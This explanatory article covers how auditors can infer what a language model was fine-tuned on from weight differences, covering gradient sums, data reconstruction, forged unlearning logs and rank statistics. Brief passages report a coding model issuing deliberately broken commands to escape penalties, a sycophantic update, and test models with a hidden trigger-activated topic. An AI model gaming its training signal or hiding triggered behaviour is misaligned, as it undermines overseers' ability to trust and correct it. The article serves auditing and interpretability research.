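# Inferring what a model was trained on from weight differences alone

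## The problem: a changed model and no record of what changed it

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. Training changes only the weights. Anyone with copies of the weights from before and after a round of training can subtract one from the other to get the exact change in each weight. Researchers have begun to ask how much an investigator can learn about the training from these changes. The question matters most when nobody has the training data any more, or when nobody outside the developer ever had it.

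Suppose a developer trains a company's purchasing assistant every few days on its recent exchanges with staff, then deletes the exchanges to comply with a privacy rule. Some months later, an auditor notices that the assistant keeps recommending one laboratory equipment supplier whose prices are unremarkable. The original version, which the company still has, doesn't favor this supplier. Several kinds of training could explain the change. Staff may have pasted the supplier's brochures into the chat, so that the assistant was trained on advertising text. The developer may have trained the assistant to copy completed orders, many of which may have gone to this supplier. Users may have clicked thumbs-up on answers that named the supplier, perhaps because it delivers quickly. The preference may also be a side effect of training on something with no visible connection to suppliers, which does happen.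 Because the exchanges are gone, the auditor has only the original and current versions of the assistant to work from.

### Why the record is missing

Frequent retraining on users' behaviour is already commercial practice. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding tool Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions with its Composer model, turns users' reactions into a training signal, and releases new weights as often as every five hours. At that rate, Cursor could release more than four hundred versions in three months.

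Deletion rules apply to stored conversations and leave model weights unchanged. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a conversation that a consumer deletes is removed from the company's storage within 30 days and excluded from future training, but models already trained on it are not changed. Anthropic may keep data longer, in de-identified form for up to five years, if users consent to training. In *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) survey a harder case, agents that serve one person and rewrite their own weights, prompts, memories or skills during use. Deleting a source record does not remove the summaries and updates that the agent derived from it, and if the agent kept no log of which update came from which exchange, nobody can trace them by inspection.

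Often the developer has the training data but keeps them private. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades AI developers out of 100, fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Developers that publish their weights don't necessarily disclose their data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, lists DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26, though both release their weights publicly.

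European law now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must state in it whether they trained on users' interactions, in what form (text, images and so on), and from which services. They must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. A summary that met these requirements would show the auditor only that the assistant had learned from text chats with staff, which the auditor already knew.

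### What training does to the weights

At every position in a text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "We should order the centrifuge from", the original assistant might give the supplier's name a probability of 2%, while the current one might give it 30%. The model computes these probabilities through many intermediate numbers, called activations. Activations change with the text, but the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

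Training usually works by gradient descent. A formula, the loss, measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, giving how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, takes the next batch and repeats. Write θ0 for the weights of the base model, the model before the training under investigation, and θ1 for those of the changed model, the model after it. The weight difference is

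Δ = θ1 − θ0

and in the plainest version of gradient descent it equals −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T), where g_t is the gradient at step t and η is the step size. So Δ is a sum over everything the model met in training, and since many different lists of terms add up to the same total, there are limits to what Δ alone can determine.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. The data can carry different signals. The simplest is plain text, where the loss falls as the model gives higher probability to each next token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to demonstrations, which are prompts with model answers, but counts only the answer tokens. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse, with the base model's probabilities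 as the reference. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers combine these methods in practice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual sequence for ChatGPT as SFT on ideal responses, followed by RL with rewards from many sources. A developer can also use the same thumbs-up click in several ways, by reusing the liked answer as a demonstration, pairing it with a disliked one for DPO, or converting the click into a reward.

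Many developers save memory by training an adapter. In the most common kind, LoRA, the change to each weight matrix is a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = (α/r)·BA, where the rank r is a small number such as 16 and α is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter stores about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. People often share adapters as separate files, which already contain the weight difference.

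### How much an answer can claim

"What was it trained on?" can mean several things, and the answers differ greatly in strength.

| Answer, from weak to strong | What it would be for the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|
| Something changed | The weights differ, and the assistant now favours a supplier that it did not favour before |
| Training method | The developer trained on ratings, with no advertising text or demonstrations |
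| Subject matter and proportions | About a fifth of the training concerned purchasing; the rest concerned travel and scheduling |
| Content taught | Answers that called this supplier reliable earned higher ratings |
| Individual examples | One particular exchange in March, with its wording |

Most older research targeted what is in the last two rows, or something close to it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) distinguishes membership inference (was this example in the training set?), dataset inference (was this dataset used?) and property inference (what was the training set like as a whole?). Estimating proportions is a newer goal. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated what share of the training data came from each of several categories, such as topics of news stories. On BERT, a small language model, its best estimates were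 off by 4.6 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares. On GPT-2 the error was 10.4 points, a much smaller improvement over guessing equal shares.

The content a model was taught is distinct from the examples that taught it. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find data that would train a model as well as the lost data did. For a classifier of news stories, they picked 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, none of them from the real training set. A model trained on those passages reached 80% accuracy, against 88% with the real data and 66% with passages picked at random. The selected passages are a good substitute, which is enough for some purposes, but not for an auditor who has to establish whether a particular salesperson planted a particular text.

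Describing the shift is different from explaining what caused it. "The assistant recommends this supplier three times as often as before" may be accurate, but it is compatible with all four histories. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) defines a task that covers both kinds of question. A method is given a base model, a changed model and any question about how they differ, and must answer in ordinary language. The question can be "What does it do differently?" or "What topic was it trained on?", but a method that can answer the first may fail on the second.

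OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a change in behavior that the company measured months before it could explain it. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The first clue was that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Staff then compared answers that the model had produced during RL, with and without creature words, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave the creature answers higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. The habit had also spread to conversations where nobody had selected the style, so where it appeared was an imperfect guide to its origin. Staff could identify the cause because the company had stored training outputs and reward scores. An outsider with only two sets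 of weights could have measured the same increase but would have had no reward scores to check.

### Why the cause decides the remedy

Once OpenAI knew the cause, it removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit from these changes, so for its use in the coding tool Codex, the company added an instruction that could suppress the habit but not remove its cause.

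Without a diagnosis, the reliable remedy is to restore the old weights. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company suspected that together they had caused the flattery. It withdrew the whole update, including the improvements. That is tolerable when an update is a few days old, but the purchasing assistant would lose months of learning.

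Partial remedies can fail if they rest on a wrong guess about the cause. For example, *Composer* learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the developers were discarding all examples with broken commands, so those failures were not penalized. Deleting more examples would not have helped. As Jackson and colleagues explain, the fix was to put the discarded examples back in and count them as failures.

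*A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) reports an experiment close to the supplier case. A model fine-tuned on 700,000 examples to judge the relevance of advertisements favoured one retailer. Retraining after randomly removing half of the retailer's examples left its rank about the same, but retraining after removing half of its favourable examples lowered it. The evidence is slight, since the retailer's own score moved only from 59.6% to 59.7%, so its rank must have fallen because rivals' scores rose. Still, the result suggests that the balance of good and bad verdicts mattered more than the number of mentions. A developer who acted on the obvious suspicion, that the retailer appeared too often in the data, would have discarded examples without correcting the bias.

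### What the investigator has to work with

In the most limited case, the investigator has only Δ, such as a downloaded adapter file, and reads it without running any model. They can compute how large the change is, which layers it is concentrated in, and its rank and direction.

Being able to run both models helps a great deal, because the investigator can feed the same text to each and compare their activations, next-token probabilities and written answers. Some investigators have less access, for example through a commercial service that returns only text. Others know more. Morris and colleagues, for example, assume the investigator knows the optimiser (the exact rule for turning gradients into steps) and the number of training steps.

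To run the models, an investigator must supply probe texts, which range from generic prompts to texts chosen with detailed knowledge of the training data. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) used 200 bland prompts, such as a request to describe a morning routine, chosen to avoid hinting at any subject. Huang and colleagues needed 2,500 labelled examples from the same source as the lost data, so the investigator must already know the source. Generic probes can also miss hidden behavior. Goel and colleagues built models that bring up a hidden topic only when the user's message opens with a particular code, so an investigator without the code sees an ordinary assistant.

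The last resource is a collection of comparison models, fine-tuned from the same base on known data, which can teach a classifier to recognize different kinds of training. Rane trained 36 adapters for a small model on 18 datasets in five fields (medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and fiction). When the collection included another adapter trained on the same dataset, the classifier named the dataset correctly every time from simple statistics of the weights. When the dataset was new to the classifier, it only had to name the field, and it was right 42% of the time from weights, 61% from activations and 64% from the models' answers, where chance is 20%. Rane had predicted that weights would do best. With so few datasets the margins of error are wide, and the margin for weights includes chance. The weight statistics were also crude, since they recorded sizes but not directions. But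 the gap between 100% and 42% comes entirely from what was in the collection, and an auditor investigating a unique set of deleted conversations would have no adapter trained on the same data for comparison.

Researchers call a method data-free if it uses neither the true training data nor any record of it. Such a method may still use other resources, such as millions of other texts or thousands of comparison models. It may also draw on the investigator's prior beliefs, which is harder to notice. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of small image classifiers and asked which dataset each had learned from. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a very well-known collection of small pictures, it correctly answered CIFAR-10, with 90% and 92% confidence. It also answered CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on fast-food photographs. When Ahmed scrambled the numbers within every layer of a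 CIFAR-10 network, so that the network no longer worked, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

A correct answer therefore does not show that the information came from the weights. The usual check is a wrong-model control, in which the auditor repeats the whole procedure on an unrelated changed model. If the method returns "supplier advertising" for both the purchasing assistant and a model fine-tuned on weather bulletins, the auditor has learned nothing about the assistant.

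## What a weight difference can and cannot determine

Δ is the sum of the training updates, so different training histories can produce the same Δ. But Δ has millions or billions of entries, which is sometimes enough to narrow the possibilities to one.

### A single training step

Suppose a developer trains the base model for one step on n examples. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on example i and ∇ℓᵢ(θ0) its gradient at the base weights. Then

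Δ = −η [∇ℓ₁(θ0) + ∇ℓ₂(θ0) + … + ∇ℓₙ(θ0)]

An investigator who knows θ0 and the step size η can compute the gradient for any example and check whether the updates from a guessed set of examples add up to Δ. However, a match doesn't prove that the model was trained on that set.

Different training examples can produce the same weight difference, as a model with two weights shows. Its prediction is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its weights start at w = (0, 0), and its loss is ½(w·x − y)², where y is the correct answer. The gradient is (w·x − y)x, which equals −yx at w = 0, so each example moves the weights by ηyx, where η is the learning rate. Training on two examples, x = (1, 0) with y = 2 and x = (0, 1) with y = 1, moves the weights by η(2, 0) + η(0, 1) = η(2, 1). Training instead on the single example x = (2, 1) with y = 1 also moves them by η(2, 1). The two resulting models are identical, so running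 them on probe inputs can't distinguish their training histories either.

More weights help. Give the model a third weight b, also starting at 0, which it adds to every prediction. The change in b is η times the sum of the labels, and this separates the two histories above. It doesn't separate the first of them from a new rival:

| Training data | Change in w | Change in b |
|---|---|---|
| x = (1, 0), y = 2 and x = (0, 1), y = 1 | η(2, 1) | 3η |
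| x = (2, 1), y = 1 | η(2, 1) | η |
| x = (⅔, ⅓), y = 3 | η(2, 1) | 3η |

The input in the last row is a weighted average of the two inputs in the first row. Outside knowledge can rule that input out. If the investigator knows that every input was either (1, 0) or (0, 1), they can work out from Δ that the labels on the (1, 0) inputs summed to 2 and the labels on the (0, 1) inputs summed to 1. They still can't tell how many examples there were of each.

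The effects of examples can also cancel over several steps. If a model has one weight that starts at 0, with input x = 1 and step size 0.5, an example with label 1 has gradient 0 − 1 = −1 and raises the weight to 0.5. A second example with label −0.5 then has gradient 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and returns the weight to 0, so Δ is 0 after training on both. In the opposite order, the same examples take the weight to −0.25 and then to 0.375, so Δ depends on the order of the examples as well as their content.

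For the purchasing assistant, the equivalent would be a month of praise for the supplier followed by a month of complaints. The two are very unlikely to cancel exactly across billions of weights, because they would differ in wording and move many weights in unrelated directions. But the assistant's preference for the supplier could disappear, and an auditor who tested only for that preference would conclude that no such training had happened.

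### What survives the summing

A sum that hides individual examples can still preserve the proportions of different categories. Suppose the data contain K categories, with n_k examples in category k and an average gradient ḡ_k. After one step on many examples,

Δ ≈ −η (n₁ḡ₁ + n₂ḡ₂ + … + n_Kḡ_K)

If the investigator can estimate the average gradients from other texts in the same categories, the only unknowns are the K counts, and Δ supplies one equation per weight. Solving for the counts requires that the averages point in sufficiently different directions and that the weights have not moved so far that gradients computed at θ0 are no longer accurate. The second condition is doubtful in real fine-tuning, which takes many steps. Even so, Huang and colleagues could estimate the shares of different news topics by comparing the weights with a geometric "footprint" of each topic. On GPT-2, their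 method worked whether they extracted the footprints after 9, 12 or 18 epochs (passes through the data), so the investigator may not need to know exactly how long training lasted.

With few enough examples, an investigator can also split the sum into its parts. *MineGrad* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct text from the gradient of one batch in LoRA fine-tuning. The gradient yields an average of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in a language model. Because the vocabulary is known, a search through it can identify which tokens went into the average. The method recovered at least 98% of the tokens on all five datasets tested when the batch held 8 sequences, but between 42% and 52% when it held 64. The auditor's Δ may combine thousands of batches, and each batch's gradient was computed at slightly different weights that nobody kept.

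### Forging a training history

Ambiguity about individual examples matters for privacy law. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) considered a developer who has to remove one person's data from a trained model. As proof, the developer might provide a log of the batch used in each training step and the weights after it (the checkpoint). A checker can recompute every step and confirm that it leads to the next checkpoint, within a small tolerance for rounding errors. Thudi and colleagues showed that a developer can sometimes forge such a log by replacing the person's data with other examples while keeping the same checkpoints. The developer could then claim to have deleted the data even though the model hasn't changed.

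Forging works because training averages gradients over batches. Two large random batches from the same source have similar average gradients, because the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/b for batches of b examples. Thudi and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits. To forge a step without a particular image, they drew random batches from the remaining images and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the forged weights were within about 10⁻⁶ of the real ones. When they drew from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error was still below 10⁻⁴. They concluded that nobody can prove from a model's weights, or even from a full set of checkpoints, that the model was never trained on a given example.

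Whether 10⁻⁶ is small enough depends on the rounding errors. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these by repeating training steps on the same data. For LeNet, the results differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same graphics processor and by 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ on a different one, so a careful checker would often notice the forgery. Replacing a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than the rounding errors, or about 100 times larger in bfloat16, a less precise number format. Replacing one example in a large batch was easier but unreliable, with errors from ten to almost 100,000 times the rounding error. It worked best for examples that the model already handled well, because their gradients are close to zero and hardly affect the average. A stricter test, which Suliman and colleagues trace to Baluta and colleagues,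 would accept no error at all. This test is feasible when the checker has the original hardware and software, and no existing forging method passes it.

An exact forgery, meaning a different batch with the same gradient, can exist in principle. Suliman and colleagues proved that in a fully connected network (where every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next), no two single examples have the same gradient, but a batch can have infinitely many exact forgeries. Their proof for batches requires the first hidden layer to have fewer units than the batch has examples. With 8 hidden units and 32 digit images, they built a different batch that matched the original gradient to about 10⁻⁷. However, the altered images may contain impossible pixel values, and the researchers know of no efficient way to find forgeries with only valid ones. Finding a valid forgery is presumably harder for text, because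 words can't be changed by tiny amounts.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare forgeries are. For the linear model used above, without b, they proved that a single example can match another's gradient exactly only if its input points along the same line. For instance, x = (4, 2) with y = 0.5 can replace x = (2, 1) with y = 1. With b included, no other example matches exactly. If the forger only has to match the gradient to within ε, the share of possible examples that work shrinks at least in proportion to ε, and for small ε in proportion to ε^d, where d is the number of values in an input. Similar bounds hold for batches and for more complex models. A forger who needs a close match must therefore construct unusual data, which a statistical test might detect. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a different defence, a system of cryptographic proofs about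 training that is designed to resist the two known ways of choosing substitute examples.

All these defences assume there is a log. The auditor of the purchasing assistant has only the first and last checkpoints, and so must consider far more possible histories than a forger could choose from. But Thudi and colleagues' forgeries replace digit images with other digit images. Similarly, one might replace an exchange about centrifuges with several similar ones. This would matter a great deal to somebody who wants that exchange deleted, but very little to an auditor asking what kind of training caused the preference. The results on forging don't settle whether ratings could produce the same change as advertising text.

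### Recovering training images from small classifiers

*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) recovered dozens of training images almost pixel for pixel, using only the weights of small networks that sort images into two classes. This result seems to contradict the points above.

Their method relies on where training ends. Let Φ(θ; x) be the network's output for image x, positive for one class and negative for the other, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The decision boundary consists of the inputs where Φ is zero, and yΦ measures how safely the network puts an image on the correct side. Even after the network classifies every training image correctly, training can reduce the loss further by enlarging the weights. Earlier theorists had proved that under certain conditions the direction of the weights then approaches a stationary point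 of this problem: find the smallest weights for which yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image. At such a point, after rescaling,

θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(θ; x₁) + … + λₙyₙ∇Φ(θ; xₙ)

where ∇Φ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. No λᵢ is negative, and λᵢ is zero for every image whose yᵢΦ is above the minimum of 1. The final weights are thus a weighted sum of gradients at the images nearest the decision boundary.

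This sum is much easier to work with than the one for ordinary training, because all its gradients are taken at the final weights, which the investigator has. Haim and colleagues started with random images and coefficients and repeatedly adjusted them to bring the right-hand side closer to θ. They added penalties for negative coefficients and pixel values outside the valid range. The method can recover only images at the minimum margin, since the others have dropped out of the equation.

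The theorem's conditions are demanding. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) states them for two-class networks trained with the logistic loss or the similar exponential loss. The network must be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by a positive number multiplies its output by a fixed power of that number. Training must use gradient descent with infinitely small steps and at some point bring the loss below 1/n. Haim and colleagues also needed small initial weights.

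Later work has relaxed some of these restrictions. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to several classes by replacing Φ with the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. It also replaced the small starting weights with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, and recovered images from networks trained on 5,000 examples, five times as many as before. A companion paper, *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023), covers other loss functions, and *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (Oz and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to classifiers built on larger pretrained models. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), however, these methods are still limited to a few thousand examples and mostly simple networks. *ImpMIA*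 uses the same equation for an easier task, picking out the real training examples from a pool of candidates.

The newest extensions start from Δ, so they suit an investigator who has the base model. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) found that reconstructing a whole training set of n images, each made of d numbers, requires well over d × n trained weights. At d × n, there is roughly one equation for each unknown. Their theory covers networks in which only the last layer trains. For 100 small colour pictures of 3,072 numbers each, the threshold is about 307,000 weights, and with ten times that number the recovered pictures looked the same as the originals. For networks that train every layer, they used the change in the last layer's weights and recovered 100 pictures from a two-layer network. In deeper networks trained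 on 10 pictures, they also saw the reconstruction error fall once the number of weights passed the threshold.

The proof by Iurada and colleagues works only if the network is nonlinear. If it were linear, sums of pairs of training images would fit just as well as the images themselves, the same problem as in the two-weight model. The researchers suspect that nobody can recover the full dataset well below the threshold, because the weights don't contain enough bits, although unusual examples might still be recoverable.

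Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, proved that recovery works with high probability in such last-layer networks above a definite, finite size. They also found that the search can be narrowed when training uses no weight decay. Each row of the change in the first layer's weights is then a weighted sum of training inputs, so the investigator can work out which directions the inputs occupied and search only among those. On artificial data that filled 30 of 60 dimensions, this roughly halved the required network width. Their tests on real pictures used 10 or 100 images and networks of two to five layers.

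Language models have enough capacity to store the fine-tuning data. Eight billion 16-bit weights take up 16 gigabytes, far more than several months of one company's chats. But the purchasing assistant violates most of the conditions. Language models aren't homogeneous, fine-tuning usually stops long before the weights reach the required pattern, and the data are words, which an investigator can't adjust smoothly as they can pixels. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the margin theory to two optimisers used for language models, but it still assumes homogeneity. Work on language models has mostly had more modest aims, such as finding texts whose gradients point along Δ.

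Even for small classifiers, the equation alone may not identify the images. Refael and colleagues proved that an investigator can often merge two training examples into a weighted average, or split one into two, and still satisfy the equation exactly. The examples must have the same label and activate the same units in the network. The network behaves like a linear model on such examples, so the ambiguity in the table above also arises in this more realistic setting. If the training data don't fill every dimension of the input space, false datasets that satisfy the equation can lie arbitrarily far from the real one.

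To see whether this matters in practice, they trained a network on 500 artificial points, all at distance 1 from the origin, and ran the reconstruction from starting guesses at various distances. Every run satisfied the equation about equally well, with final scores between 330 and 332, but the recovered points were worse the further the starting distance was from 1. For real pictures, they shifted all the pixel values by a constant before training and ran the attack without information about the shift. After a shift of 0.5 (valid values run from 0 to 1), the attack recovered only vague likenesses of a few images, and many of these likenesses looked like averages of several images. After a shift of 5, it failed completely.

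These results are compatible with those of Iurada and colleagues, who rescale every image to the same known length. Knowing the length rules out false datasets made by merging or splitting examples, because the average of two different points on a sphere lies inside the sphere and so has the wrong length. Haim and colleagues similarly used a known property of the data when they restricted pixels to their valid range.

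### Weighing evidence against expectation

Since different histories can produce the same change, or changes too similar to tell apart, an investigator has to weigh them. Bayes' rule describes how:

P(kind | Δ) ∝ P(Δ | kind) × P(kind)

The left side is the probability that the model was trained on a kind of experience, such as advertising text or user ratings, given the observed weight change. It is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The likelihood is the probability that this kind of training would produce this change, and the prior is the probability of this kind of training before anyone looked at the weights.

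The likelihood averages over all the datasets of a given kind, so the auditor can tolerate a good deal of ambiguity about the exact dataset: two sets of ratings that give the same Δ both count towards "ratings". No one can calculate this average for a language model, so investigators estimate it by checking how often changes like Δ turn up among comparison models trained on each kind of data. Because no comparison model will match Δ in billions of weights, they must compare a summary, such as the size of the change or its rank, and they lose any information the summary leaves out. The comparison models' training must also resemble the real training in other respects. If they trained for ten times as long, investigators could mistake the effect of longer training for the effect of a different kind of data.

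The prior comes from outside the weights, perhaps from the developer's privacy policy, common industry practice or a hunch. Using such a prior is fine, but a strong one can look like a finding. Suppose the auditor considers only ratings and advertising text, and gives ratings a 90% chance because the policy mentions thumbs-up clicks. The change in weights has a feature that appears in 40% of comparison models trained on ratings and 40% of those trained on advertising text. Because the feature is equally common in both groups, the probability of ratings stays at 90%. The auditor could truthfully report that this figure came from "analysis of the weights", even though the weights did not change it.

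Now suppose the feature appears in 20% of the ratings models and 60% of the advertising models. The odds for ratings fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so ratings is still the more likely answer, with 75% probability, even though the evidence favours advertising. An auditor should therefore report the likelihood ratio, 3:1 in favour of advertising, separately from the conclusion, so that readers with different expectations can combine it with their own prior odds.

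In the two-weight model without b, the pair of examples and the single example each produce Δ with certainty, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and any preference between them comes from the prior. Similarly, in Refael and colleagues' experiment, the equation fitted every reconstruction about equally well, and the starting guess determined which one was produced.

Priors are harder to spot when nobody wrote them down, as when Claude answered CIFAR-10 for a network whose weights Ahmed had scrambled. The wrong-model control helps because substituting an unrelated Δ changes the likelihood but not the prior. However, the control can't reveal a possibility that the auditor never listed. The probabilities of advertising, copied orders and ratings will add up to 100% even if the real cause was training data with no visible connection to suppliers.

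## Telling the training method from the size, rank and direction of the change

The simplest summaries of a weight difference describe its size, its shape (whether a few strong patterns dominate it) and its direction.

### Singular values, rank and cosine

A layer of a language model multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix W to produce a list of output numbers. Training changes W by ΔW. The singular value decomposition splits this change into simple parts:

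ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input pattern, v, by adding one output pattern, u. The singular value σ is the strength of the response. All the patterns have length 1, the input patterns are at right angles to each other, and so are the output patterns. By convention, σ₁ is the largest singular value.

The usual measure of size is the Frobenius norm, ‖ΔW‖_F = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), which also equals the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Two common measures of shape are

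stable rank = ‖ΔW‖_F² / σ₁²

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

A change made of n equally strong parts has a stable rank and an effective rank of n. When one part dominates, stable rank drops towards 1, while effective rank drops less because it gives more weight to the many weak parts.

The cosine compares the directions of two changes. Multiply their matching entries, add up the products, and divide by both Frobenius norms. The result is 1 if the changes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Here are four possible changes to a tiny layer with two inputs and two outputs:

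| Change | Rows of ΔW | Singular values | Stable rank | Effective rank | Cosine with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0), (0, 1) | 3, 1 | 1.11 | 1.75 | 1 |
| −A | (−3, 0), (0, −1) | 3, 1 | 1.11 | 1.75 | −1 |
| B | (0, 3), (1, 0) | 3, 1 | 1.11 | 1.75 | 0 |
| C | (2, 0), (0, 2) | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 |

A, −A and B have the same size and shape, but adding −A would undo A, and B connects each input to the other output. C has a different shape but points in nearly the same direction as A.

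### Checking the difference before measuring it

These statistics are useful only if the investigator subtracts the model that fine-tuning started from. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found a case where it would be easy to subtract the wrong one. The small open model OLMo 2 1B is available both as a base model and after SFT, but the cosine between the two full sets of weights is 0.00, so the SFT version did not start from that base. It apparently started from a late pretraining checkpoint, which the developers published separately and which has a cosine of 0.995 with the SFT version.

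The rank measures did not distinguish the wrong difference from the right one. The stable rank, as a fraction of its maximum, was 0.077 for the wrong difference, 0.080 for the right one and 0.336 for random numbers. The cosine between the two models' weights is the better check. It was at least 0.99 for all seven official pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that Altaf examined. It was between 0.20 and 0.60 for models that had trained much longer on code or mathematics, so a value that low doesn't prove that two models are unrelated.

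Rounding should also be checked, because many models use bfloat16, which keeps only about two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a training step that changes a weight by less than roughly 1/256 of its value disappears in this format. These small steps are lost unless the training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where they can add up. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, trained a small model without a precise copy and found that between 36% and 99% of its weights could never change, depending on the learning rate. Altaf also trained without a precise copy in a first round of experiments and had to repeat them.

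An investigator can count how many entries of Δ are exactly zero. In the official OLMo 2 1B models, 39% of the entries were zero for the DPO stage and 52% for the RL stage that followed. Altaf also simulated the rounding errors, and only 13% of the singular values in the DPO update and 3% in the RL update were larger than rounding alone could produce. If an assistant gets a small update every few days, much of each change could easily be just as hard to distinguish from rounding error.

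### Shape alone

To test whether the shape of the change depends on the kind of training, Altaf fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on several kinds of text with the same optimiser settings and number of tokens. One dataset was Wikipedia articles with the words in random order, which left little to learn except how common each word is. As a noise baseline, Altaf measured the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table gives stable rank as a fraction of its maximum.

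| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Wikipedia with scrambled words | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| DPO on real preferences | 0.053 | not run |
| DPO with half the preferences swapped | 0.055 | not run |
| Pure noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

All the training updates are far more concentrated than noise, which is a sign that something was learned. Effective rank shows this much less clearly. It was 0.816 for SFT on Qwen and 0.928 for noise, and someone who saw only the SFT value might conclude that the update was almost random.

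The shape of the weight change is a poor guide to subject matter, however. On Qwen, training on instructions, Wikipedia or code produces changes of almost the same shape. On SmolLM2 the shapes do differ, and by much more than between repeated runs on fresh samples of the same data. But the amount of training also affects shape. When Altaf trained Qwen on 2.7 times as much code, the stable rank rose from 0.094 to 0.114, a bigger change than any between the three subjects. DPO has a lower stable rank than SFT, but training on scrambled text gives an even lower one, so a low stable rank does not by itself indicate preference training.

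In the most informative control, Altaf took the same 10,000 pairs of answers and swapped "better" and "worse" in a random half of them, leaving no consistent preference to learn. On new pairs, the model trained on real preferences favours the better answer 65% of the time, while the control does so 51% of the time, which is chance. Yet the two models' updates have the same size and almost the same stable rank. For an auditor who measures only size and stable rank, the likelihood ratio between real and meaningless preferences is therefore close to 1.

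### Why the sign survives

The DPO updates from real labels and from half-swapped labels differ in direction. For each pair of answers, an early DPO step moves the weights roughly along g_better − g_worse, where g is the direction that makes an answer more probable. Swapping a pair's labels reverses its step exactly. If raters consistently prefer polite answers, each pair contributes a small push towards politeness and a larger push that depends on the particular wording. The pushes towards politeness add up with real labels but cancel when half the labels are swapped. The pushes from the wording remain in both cases. They come from the same texts and use the same input and output patterns, so the overall shape of the update hardly changes.

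Altaf first compared the updates by how much their 16 strongest output patterns overlapped. This measure ignores sign, since a change and its opposite have the same patterns, and it could not separate real DPO runs from the swapped control. One real run overlapped 0.28 with a second real run and 0.27 with the control.

The cosine, which keeps the sign, was 0.084 between the two real runs and 0.001 between the second real run and the control. A cosine of 0.084 is small, but two random changes to matrices of this size typically have a cosine within a few thousandths of zero. The first real run and the control had a cosine of 0.040, although by the argument above it should be near zero. Those two runs used the same pairs of answers, which may have left something in common that reversing the labels does not cancel. The two real runs also shared 16% of their pairs, so Altaf does not treat 0.084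 as a measure of the preference alone.

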